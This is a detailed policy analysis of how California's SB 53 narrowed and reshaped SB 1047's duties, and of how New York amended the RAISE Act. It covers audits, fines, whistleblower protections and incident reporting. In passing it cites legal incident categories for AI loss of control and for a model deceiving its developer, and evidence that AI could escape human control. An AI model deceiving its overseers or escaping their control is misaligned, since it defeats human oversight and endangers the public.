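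Newsom signed SB 53 with the computing threshold still in it. Unless he had changed his mind about thresholds, the one in SB 1047 can't have been enough on its own to make him veto that bill.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The other contributors came from the same three institutions, and none listed an AI company as an affiliation.

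The group published a draft on March 18, 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and nonprofits. It released the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify," meaning the state should draw on developers' expertise but have independent people check their claims.

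Several commenters thought the draft unfairly compared AI developers with tobacco and oil companies, because AI developers had published safety plans voluntarily. The group kept the comparisons but stated in the final report that it was not suggesting AI companies share those industries' motives. It also added new evidence of risk and strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power.

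### What the group recommended

The main recommendation was that developers publish more. Bommasani and colleagues relied on a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on their openness. The companies averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks, 31 percent for disclosing what they did to reduce them, and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models after release. The group wanted public information about training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and the use of models across the economy. SB 53 took up safety, security and testing, but not training data or economic use.

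The group also argued that developers can't fully understand the risks of their own models, so outsiders need to test them as well. Outside researchers far outnumber a company's own testers, have more varied backgrounds and don't depend on the company for money. But companies' terms of service often forbid this research, so the group favored a legal safe harbor for people who do it in the public interest. The July versions of SB 53 contained no safe harbor, although they stopped developers from silencing outside firms hired to assess risks.

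The group pointed out that a company can act dangerously without breaking any law, for instance by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. It suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report such conduct in good faith, and SB 53 did so for reports of catastrophic risk.

The group recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields had sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones. It also warned that even mandatory systems miss many incidents. For example, compliance seems to be low for reporting bad reactions to vaccines.

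SB 53 followed this advice on incidents closely, but it departed from the group's advice on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that computing power should not be the only test of which companies a law covers, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. They thought it could serve at most as an easy first filter for finding companies that might deserve closer attention. They also cautioned against general measures of company size, since small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

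The privacy committee's staff justified adding a $100 million revenue test by quoting the criticism of computing thresholds, though revenue is itself a general measure of company size. They noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal it published on July 7. The test protects startups, which the governor's working group accepted as a legitimate aim. But it doesn't make the bill any better at identifying dangerous models, and the committee seems to have followed Anthropic more closely than it followed the working group.

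### What the historical cases support

The working group had little direct evidence about AI regulation, so it drew on the history of other industries. Its tobacco case is the most relevant to SB 53. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and tobacco companies confirmed it in their own research while publicly stressing doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The companies had lobbied for that line instead of something stronger, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in a South Dakota bill.

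Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to reveal what they knew. In a 1998 settlement with state and territorial attorneys general, they agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that secrecy about a product's safety can lead to costly lawsuits that openness would have prevented, and that stronger warnings could have done more to change smoking behavior. That is plausible, but the case also shows that an industry can weaken a disclosure law by shaping its text, and that liability can force disclosure when such a law fails to.

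The group itself wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. Critics, including Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), later used the line to argue against the law that grew out of the report.

In a similar case from the oil industry, ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The group thought independent assessment would have given policymakers the evidence sooner. It also drew a lesson about timing from the early internet. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread to 5 to 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. Researchers had known about the weaknesses it exploited for years, but by the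 time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was too well established to replace.

The report also briefly describes three regulatory successes, none of which is a transparency law: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Regulators evaluate the safety of pesticides and fine people who misuse them. Building codes specify the height of a stair. Federal law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, over the auto industry's opposition. If these are the models to copy, they support binding safety standards.

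The group could reply that such standards came after a lot of learning. Builders refined their codes through trial and error, and the seat belt mandate took nearly a decade of fact-finding and debate. AI has no comparable body of knowledge yet. That is a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure, but the group also warned that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

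### How little the report says about liability

None of the report's eight principles deals with liability, conditions for releasing a model or the ability to shut one down. Bommasani and colleagues discuss lawsuits mainly as a consequence of legislators failing to act, which leaves courts to apply old law to new technology case by case, after the harm. They also suggest that developers could face fewer lawsuits if they published their safety practices and had them verified. They don't consider whether a developer should be liable for a catastrophe, one of the most disputed questions about SB 1047.

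Transformer found it ironic that the group's recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from liability. SB 1047 would also have required published safety frameworks, outside checks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The group's report therefore gave Wiener good grounds for bringing those duties back, but not for leaving out liability, which it hadn't examined.

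### SB 53 grows

The February version of SB 53 mostly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), and its lack of reporting or auditing requirements disappointed some safety advocates. The Senate passed a similar version 37 to 0 in May, before Wiener had added any of the duties the law is now known for.

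On July 8, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener added provisions that would require large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents. He ended one social media message about the new version with the words "No liability." He called the text a "working draft" and invited comments.

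The privacy committee heard the bill on July 16 and strengthened it, as it had SB 1047 a year earlier, but this time Wiener agreed to all the changes. The committee lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It required developers to state the level of capability at which they would consider a model dangerous, and what they would do if a model reached it. It also set the fines, which the July 8 text had left blank.

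The committee's largest addition was a requirement for annual third-party audits starting in 2030, which legislators removed before the bill passed. Committee staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They accepted that few firms could yet do such audits, but argued that a legal requirement announced years ahead would help create a market for them.

The table compares SB 1047 as it passed with SB 53 after the July 16 amendments.

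| SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | No such duty | Gone |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish the reasons for releasing it | Gone as a duty, replaced by disclosure |
| Be able to shut the model down | State whether the company can | Gone as a duty, replaced by disclosure |
| State can sue for damages | Fines only | Gone |
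| Put safeguards in place before training starts | No duties tied to training | Gone |
| Cloud companies check the identity of large customers | No such duty | Gone |
| Test for critical harm before release | Describe the company's own tests, carry them out and publish the results | Weaker |
| Annual audits from 2026 | Annual audits from 2030 | Weaker |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Mostly weaker |
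| Fines of up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, but only after harm or imminent risk | Fines of up to $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat of the worst kind, with no need to show harm | Smaller but easier to impose |
| Write, follow and publish a safety framework | The same | Returned |
| Protect whistleblowers | The same in most respects | Returned |

The idea of reasonable care remained in the bill's introductory findings, where the legislature would declare that safety "will depend in part on large developers taking due care." Such findings explain a law's purpose but don't oblige anyone to do anything.

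SB 1047 would have prohibited some model releases, but SB 53 prohibited none and required only disclosure. Under the July 8 text of SB 53, a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk had to publish its reasoning. The committee extended this requirement to every new model covered by the company's framework.

The committee also added disclosure of the ability to shut a model down. Staff pointed to the problem of open-source models, but the final text of SB 1047 had already limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. The problem justified exempting only open-source models.

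In some respects SB 53 required more openness than SB 1047. The report with each new model had to include the results of any risk assessments and the level of access given to outside testers. Developers also had to publish their assessments of risks from models used only inside the company, which might be more advanced than any on sale.

### The skipped test under SB 53

In the earlier example of the skipped virus test, the company released a model without a check it had promised in its safety framework, and nobody was harmed. SB 1047's final text allowed a fine only if the violation created an imminent risk to public safety. Under the July version of SB 53, the state could fine the company up to $100,000 for knowingly breaking its own framework, or up to $1 million if the violation created a material risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 was the stronger bill for this kind of violation,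 although $100,000 is trivial to a company that spends $100 million on training.

If people then died in an epidemic, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, plus damages. SB 53 would still cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million and would not itself provide for damages.

If the company had never promised the check, a court applying SB 1047 could still have decided that a careful developer would have arranged one. Under SB 53, the company would have broken no rule, provided it was honest about what it did. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The bill does not discourage this, though bad publicity might.

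### The argument for disclosure first

Supporters of SB 53 had a serious argument that it was a better first law than SB 1047, because nobody yet knows how to measure the dangers of these models well. Bommasani and colleagues called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc." A legislature that wrote detailed safety standards in 2025 would probably have got some of them wrong. Courts deciding whether a developer had acted reasonably would have had little public information about what developers actually did.

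Disclosure would help fill this gap. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote to the privacy committee that the bill aimed both to address severe risks and to "gather more evidence" about them. The Intelligence Horizon's podcast *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy* describes Thomas Woodside, the group's co-founder, as a lead advocate for the bill. Each of the bill's main duties would supply different evidence. Published frameworks would show which precautions companies considered necessary, and outsiders could compare them. Reports on new models would show what companies' tests had found, and incident reports would show where precautions had failed. Legislators could then base stricter rules on methods that had worked.

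Disclosure also requires fairly little extra work, because companies already produce most of this information for their own use. It can also help establish liability, since, as Transformer pointed out, a court could use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. SB 53 expressly left existing law in place, so victims could still sue a developer for ordinary negligence. But it omitted the new statutory duty in SB 1047 and the attorney general's power to enforce that duty before any harm occurred.

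Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as applying the experts' findings. He praised the "brilliant research" in the draft report, and his statement to the privacy committee tied the bill's main provisions to the group's recommendations. His office's September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, adds that the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field.

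At least one prominent critic of SB 1047 took a milder view of its successor. Dean Ball, who had since advised the White House on AI, told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risks wouldn't make the average American trust AI companies more, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." His support was lukewarm, but it suggests that he had objected to SB 1047's particular rules rather than to all regulation of frontier AI.

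The argument from uncertainty is a stronger reason to add disclosure than to drop the duty of reasonable care. That duty doesn't tell a developer which tests to run, and it becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid a rigid checklist of tests, but SB 1047 didn't contain one by the time it passed.

SB 53 also had no mechanism for tightening its rules in response to evidence. From 2027, the attorney general would send the legislature an annual summary of incidents, but the bill did not require legislators to then reconsider liability or release conditions.

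### What the veto taught

The competing view is that Wiener mainly learned what Newsom would sign. Transformer called SB 53 a "watered-down bill" designed to carry out the experts' recommendations "without spooking industry critics." According to Mukherjee, who reported on a talk by Wiener for the news site The American Bazaar, Wiener wrote a bill focused on liability, the industry hated it, the governor vetoed it, and Wiener turned to transparency.

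Wiener had already left out liability, release conditions and the shutdown duty in February 2025, before the working group published even its draft report, so the report can't have persuaded him to drop them. He used it only to add provisions, so the group's influence made SB 53 stronger. He made the cuts between September 2024 and February 2025, when there were no bill versions to compare and no hearings.

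Wiener may have kept the February bill short because he meant it as a placeholder while he waited for the experts. That wouldn't explain why he left liability out in July, when he was free to add it and instead advertised that the bill didn't include it.

New evidence about AI doesn't explain the narrowing either. By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence that AI could help novices build weapons, or escape human control, had grown since the March draft of their report. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. DeepSeek had also shown that a developer could reach a given level of performance with less computing power, which weakened the case for a computing threshold. Drafters responding to this evidence would probably have strengthened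 the duties and changed the threshold, but SB 53 weakened SB 1047's duties and kept its computing threshold.

All of this is consistent with Wiener still caring about safety and meaning the transparency rules seriously. A legislator who believes that a weaker law is worth having, and that the governor will veto a stronger one, has a good reason to write the weaker one. But in that case Wiener would have dropped liability because he expected a veto, and the case for disclosure would be a reason to accept what remained.

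Companies' influence on that response is harder to determine. Anthropic's 2024 letter had accepted some liability for developers after a catastrophe, though the Chamber of Commerce had not. SB 53 left out even that liability, a larger cut than Anthropic had asked for.

The public record is unlikely to settle the matter. When reporters asked for legislative records that might show who had influenced SB 53, the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Letters about SB 53 are also of limited help on liability, because the bill never contained a liability provision that anyone needed to ask Wiener to remove.

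## Edits in the last weeks of session: SB 53 in August and September 2025

When SB 53 left the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, it required annual audits, protected contractors who reported dangers, and allowed fines of up to $10 million. By September 5, legislators had removed all three provisions. In a staff analysis for its September 11 hearing, the committee listed 13 changes and said they were all made "to address opposition concerns."

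### Two rounds of edits

The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the first round of edits. According to LegiScan, the committee put SB 53 on its suspense file on August 20 and released it on August 29, by 11 votes to 1, with amendments that appeared in print on September 2. According to the privacy committee's summary of that version, the revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The summary also lists five of the provisions added in July but leaves out the audits, so the Appropriations Committee had probably deleted the audits. The bill still protected contractors and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer.

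The second round, on the Assembly floor on September 5, made most of the other changes.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $1 million, depending on the violation; $10 million for repeating the worst kind | $1 million for any violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
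| Updating the definition of a large developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reported in every case | Reported only if someone dies or is injured |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not preempted | Preempted |
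| Revenue test for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Frontier developers below the revenue test | No duties | A short report on each model, incident reports and whistleblower rules |

### Audits

Under the July text, the auditor would have checked whether a large developer had substantially followed its safety framework, and would also have listed any passages too vague to check. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to its records, and the auditor would have had to send the attorney general a short summary within 30 days.

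The check for vagueness was important because SB 53 lets each company write its own rules and fines it for breaking them, and a company that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly break that promise. The July text also guarded against vague promises by requiring frameworks to describe each subject "in specific detail." The enacted law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject.

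The attorney general can still sue a company that ignores its framework, but will have to learn of the breach some other way, most likely from an employee. Legislators narrowed the protection for employees at the same time.

### Fines

The San Francisco Public Press reported that late edits to SB 53 cut the maximum fine by "an order of magnitude," from $10 million to $1 million. That is correct, but the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe and had done so before. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million in July and has not changed.

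The maximum fine for lesser violations went up. In the example of the skipped virus test, a company knowingly broke its own framework and nobody was harmed. If the breach created no material risk of death or serious injury, the July text capped the fine at $100,000. The enacted law caps it at $1 million, with the amount depending on the violation's severity. A company that accidentally published a report late would have faced a fine of at most $10,000 under the July text, and could have avoided a fine for a first violation by fixing the problem within 30 days. The enacted law has no such grace period. In a joint letter on the final text, three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

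So the cut mainly helps a company that repeatedly and knowingly endangers people. Such a company may never exist, but it is the kind that most needs deterring, and $1 million is trivial to any developer with revenue above $500 million.

### Whistleblowers

The July text defined "employee" broadly enough to include freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who dealt with catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms they had hired to assess risks. The enacted law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Committee staff pointed out that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

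California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law covers employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. A sales manager who tells the state that an AI company has broken SB 53 should therefore still be protected. But the general law doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming, or reports of dangers that don't involve a violation of law. The September edits mattered most for contractors, and for employees outside safety roles who notice such a danger.

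The San Francisco Public Press went further, arguing that SB 53 generally protects employees only after someone has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe. This seems to confuse two definitions. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but a covered employee may also report that the developer has broken the law's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Both can happen before any harm. When the newspaper asked Wiener in November whether protection applied before harm, he replied, "I think it would be before or after." He was roughly right, though the article presents his answer as a sign that he didn't know his own bill.

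The main limit on SB 53's protection for employees is the size of the danger they report. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who expects a model to kill ten people therefore has no protection under SB 53 unless the company has also broken a rule.

Some of the July protections survived. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights. Some specialists missed the late change to the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on the signed law, *California's SB 53*, still lists contractors among the people it protects.

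### Updates, internal models and local rules

The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature every year, and any change needs a new bill. A reasonable argument for this amendment is that an official who enforces a law gains a lot of power by also deciding whom it covers. But it makes updates slower and lets the affected companies lobby against each one. Newsom had written in his veto message that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself," and this amendment makes that harder.

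Legislators also kept the public from seeing companies' assessments of the models they use internally. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from such models. Committee staff had called these assessments particularly important because the worst risks may appear before a model's release. The enacted law instead requires developers to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers can't check the companies' reasoning.

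This change is better justified than most of the others, because an assessment of an unreleased model might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. The business groups quoted a warning from the governor's working group that developers should disclose "concrete vulnerabilities" carefully. They still objected to quarterly summaries, calling them unnecessary and a target for hackers.

The preemption of local rules removed none of SB 53's requirements for developers, but it stops a city such as San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, from passing stricter rules if the state's prove too weak.

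### The loss of two substitutes

Two deletions received less attention because the staff's list describes them only as "simplifying disclosure requirements." One was a duty to publish the reasons for each model release, which the July text had substituted for SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. The other was a duty to say whether the company could shut its models down, which had replaced SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

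The enacted law requires neither disclosure. With each new model, a large developer has to summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The framework has to describe how the company reviews risks when deciding on a release, but the company doesn't have to explain any particular decision. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required that explanation, and SB 1047, a year before, would have banned dangerous releases.

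The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. The July text counted a model as dangerous if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack." The enacted definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write the software for a power grid attack that causes $2 billion in damage, but its members choose the targets and approve each step. The July definition would have covered this attack, but the enacted one probably doesn't, because people supervised it. Wiener himself told the committee on September 11 that he was worried about models that "make it easier" to shut down the electric grid.

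### A stolen model

The edit to incident reporting changed only a few words. Suppose an AI company discovers on March 1 that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model, but nobody has been hurt yet.

Under the July version of SB 53, critical safety incidents included "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights." The theft fits this definition, so the company would have had to report it to the attorney general by March 16. If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have had to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general would have had to review the report and could have shared it with the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

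The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the enacted definition, which adds the words "that results in death or bodily injury." Nobody has died or been injured, so the company doesn't have to report the theft under SB 53. The theft also doesn't fit the other kinds of incident, which are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

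The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. It is meant to warn the authorities of imminent danger, but for stolen weights it now takes effect only after someone has been hurt.

If someone uses the stolen model in June to make a nerve agent that kills three people, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The company has 15 days to report it, but that period starts only when the company discovers that the killers used its model, which they have no reason to reveal.

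Thieves can also make a stolen model more dangerous. Thomas Woodside, whose group co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a stolen model probably still has some safeguards, but that someone who fully controls it can "train those away." An early report would give the authorities time to look for the thief or prepare for misuse.

The July wording was arguably too broad. "Unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening a file without permission, and the governor's working group had warned that broad definitions can make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. But the drafters could have narrowed the wording less by borrowing a condition that the enacted law applies to deceptive models, which requires a report if the behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." That condition would have excluded the engineer's carelessness while still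 covering theft.

The edits removed another early-warning requirement from the July text. It required a report the first time a model reached a capability level that its own developer had defined as dangerous.

### What got stronger

The September amendments extended the law to frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. These developers must report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish a short report with each new model. The short report is undemanding because it covers such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, most of which a company would advertise anyway. The duty to report incidents is more useful, because it applies however small the company is. However, companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer need a safety framework.

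Large developers must now review their frameworks at least once a year. The frameworks must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and what internal governance ensures that it follows its own rules.

The amendments in the privacy committee's July analysis had already lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50, though the San Francisco Public Press also dates this change to September 5. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, had told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later explained the threshold by saying, "We had to pick a number." Legislators made this change while they were strengthening the bill, seven weeks before the last cuts, so the bill's supporters didn't get it in return for those cuts.

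### Who asked for the changes

Shortly after the governor's working group published its final report in June, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill," according to a Politico report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. Mebust told the newspaper that the later changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet, which represents large technology companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance."

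Wiener said at the September 11 hearing that he had worked "with stakeholders including the administration" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither said which changes the administration had wanted.

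For individual changes, the evidence varies a good deal.

| Change | Evidence of who wanted it |
|---|---|
| Narrower whistleblower protection | Encode's Sunny Gandhi said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on it; opponents' letters objected strongly to the early drafts |
| Less detailed disclosures | The Chamber of Progress had attacked the required detail as impractical; the three business groups thanked Wiener for reducing it |
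| Confidential treatment of internal assessments | The business groups raised trade secrets and security; Wiener defended it as a protection for companies |
| Option to accept equivalent federal rules | OpenAI had asked Newsom for something similar |
| No audits | The staff's general reference to "opposition concerns"; earlier doubts about whether enough auditors existed |
| No rulemaking by the attorney general | Only the staff's general reference |
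| Preemption of local rules | Only the staff's general reference |

The evidence on whistleblowers is the strongest because it comes from a supporter of the bill, Gandhi. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had asked Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing confidential information. He had some sympathy with the companies, saying that if too many people qualified for protection, more would use it unfairly against them.

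OpenAI wrote to Newsom that the state should treat a company as compliant if it already followed federal or international frameworks. The letter didn't mention SB 53 by name, according to the news story *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The enacted law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules at least as strict as its own, which committee staff thought might lead to a national standard for reporting incidents. This gave OpenAI part of what it wanted but doesn't prove that the letter caused the change.

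Anthropic had hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates, and one of its partners spoke in favor of the bill at the September hearing. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. None of this shows that Anthropic asked for any particular cut. In July it had published a proposal with a revenue test of $100 million, so it isn't an obvious source of the higher figure.

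The business groups didn't get everything they wanted. They asked for more time to investigate incidents and a clear exemption from responsibility for models that others had modified. They also objected that the bill ignored dangerous models from small companies, a problem that the $500 million test made worse. They thanked Wiener for his changes but remained opposed unless he made more. So the phrase "opposition concerns" can't mean that the opponents had asked for every change on the list.

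### What the state won't disclose

The California legislature doesn't publish records of who changes a bill. In an interview on September 17, less than a week after the final vote, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his office why the bill was amended and who was involved, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." His chief of staff, legislative director and communications director didn't answer the newspaper's later emails.

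In response to the newspaper's records request, the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office. It did so under an exemption that allows the legislature to keep such records secret but doesn't require it to, so the committee could have released them.

An Assembly rule sent the bill back to committee for a hearing on September 11 because the floor amendments were so extensive, but the chair limited each side to two witnesses with two minutes each. Staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Wiener went through the main amendments, including the new fine and the loss of the attorney general's rulemaking power. He didn't mention that the bill no longer required audits, protected contractors or made companies report every theft of model weights, and no legislator asked about those changes. The staff analysis listed all three.

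### The experts' advice

The late edits to SB 53 removed several provisions that the governor's working group had recommended. This is hard to reconcile with supporters' description of the bill as carrying out the group's recommendations. The group had called outside assessment of risks "essential." In July, committee staff cited that advice as a reason for requiring audits, and in September they acknowledged that the audit requirement, by then deleted, had matched it. The group had also wanted a way to update thresholds and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, protection for contractors and other third parties.

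The group never recommended this particular audit. It mostly wanted outsiders to test the models themselves, whereas SB 53's auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own plan. But legislators didn't replace the audit with independent testing. The enacted law requires companies to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and a company can report that it used none.

Cost, the Appropriations Committee's official concern, explains little about the edits. Before the floor amendments, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and said it would need new funding. The amendments moved much of the work to the Office of Emergency Services, whose costs might also reach the low millions of dollars a year, according to the privacy committee's summary of the September 5 text. The audits would have cost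 the state very little, because developers would have hired the auditors and the attorney general would have handled only short summaries.

The immaturity of AI auditing is a better argument for deleting the audit requirement. People who commented on the working group's draft had pointed out that the field lacked agreed standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The July text did little to ensure good audits. It required auditors to have some expertise in compliance and in AI safety, but set up no accreditation system and capped their fines at $10,000. A poor audit could have given the public false confidence. But the requirement wouldn't have started until 2030, to give the field time to develop, and legislators could have delayed it again if auditors still weren't ready. The idea of mandatory audits returned after SB 53 became law.

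The most convincing explanation for cutting the audits and the contractors' protection is that Wiener needed Newsom's signature. He seems to have had enough votes in the legislature. The privacy committee had approved the stronger July text 10 to 0, and the final bill passed the Assembly with 18 more votes than it needed. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and his administration helped negotiate the amendments to this one. If Wiener made the cuts to avoid a second veto, that was political learning, and it may have been a sensible trade, because a veto would have left California with no incident reports or published frameworks. But nobody has shown whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill that required audits, or whether any objections from his office began there or with the companies.

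## Rewriting after passage: the RAISE Act's chapter amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, before SB 53 contained any duty to publish a safety framework. The New York bill also banned the release of dangerous models, which SB 53 never did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after its sponsors agreed to replace nearly all of its text, mostly with wording from SB 53, which California had by then enacted.

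The sponsors had plenty of votes. Party-by-party figures in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) add up to 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill supported it. The obstacle was getting Hochul's signature, much as getting Newsom's had been for Wiener.

### What legislators cut before passage

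Bores's memo introducing the bill listed four things AI developers needed to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. By the time of the vote, legislators had removed the third-party review and the employee protection, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on how well the company had followed the law, and the company would have published a redacted copy of the report. The Senate's June 10 print, which both houses passed, contains no audit requirement.

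Several law firms have written otherwise. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* all describe annual audits as part of the law Hochul signed. At least two of them seem to have used superseded versions of the bill. Kilpatrick cites print A6453-A, the second-to-last version. Cooley describes a $5 million spending test for large developers that is in the March text but not in the version that passed. The Senate's website may have added to the confusion, because a reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article found that the site's download link led to the first version of the bill.

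Legislators cut audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act six months before Hochul sent them her rewrite. Cooley wrongly attributes both cuts to the 2026 amendments.

MultiState reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, but doesn't say who raised them. Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. Redundancy would be a good reason to cut it, but the March text did more than protect ordinary employees. It included contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and it let an employee who suffered retaliation collect up to $10,000. It would also have made developers post notices of these rights, which helps people who have never read the Labor Law.

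Legislators made several less noticeable cuts at the same time. The March version would have required a company planning its first frontier model to publish a safety framework before training it. It would also have required every large developer's framework to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The June version dropped both rules. It also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for misuse by others. The March test was whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under the June test, the developer's actions also had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse had to be both foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

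The March version capped fines at 5 percent of the company's total spending on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. The June version replaced these with flat caps of $10 million and $30 million. The caps are the same for a company that has spent $200 million, but for one that has spent $2 billion, the cap on a first fine fell from $100 million to $10 million.

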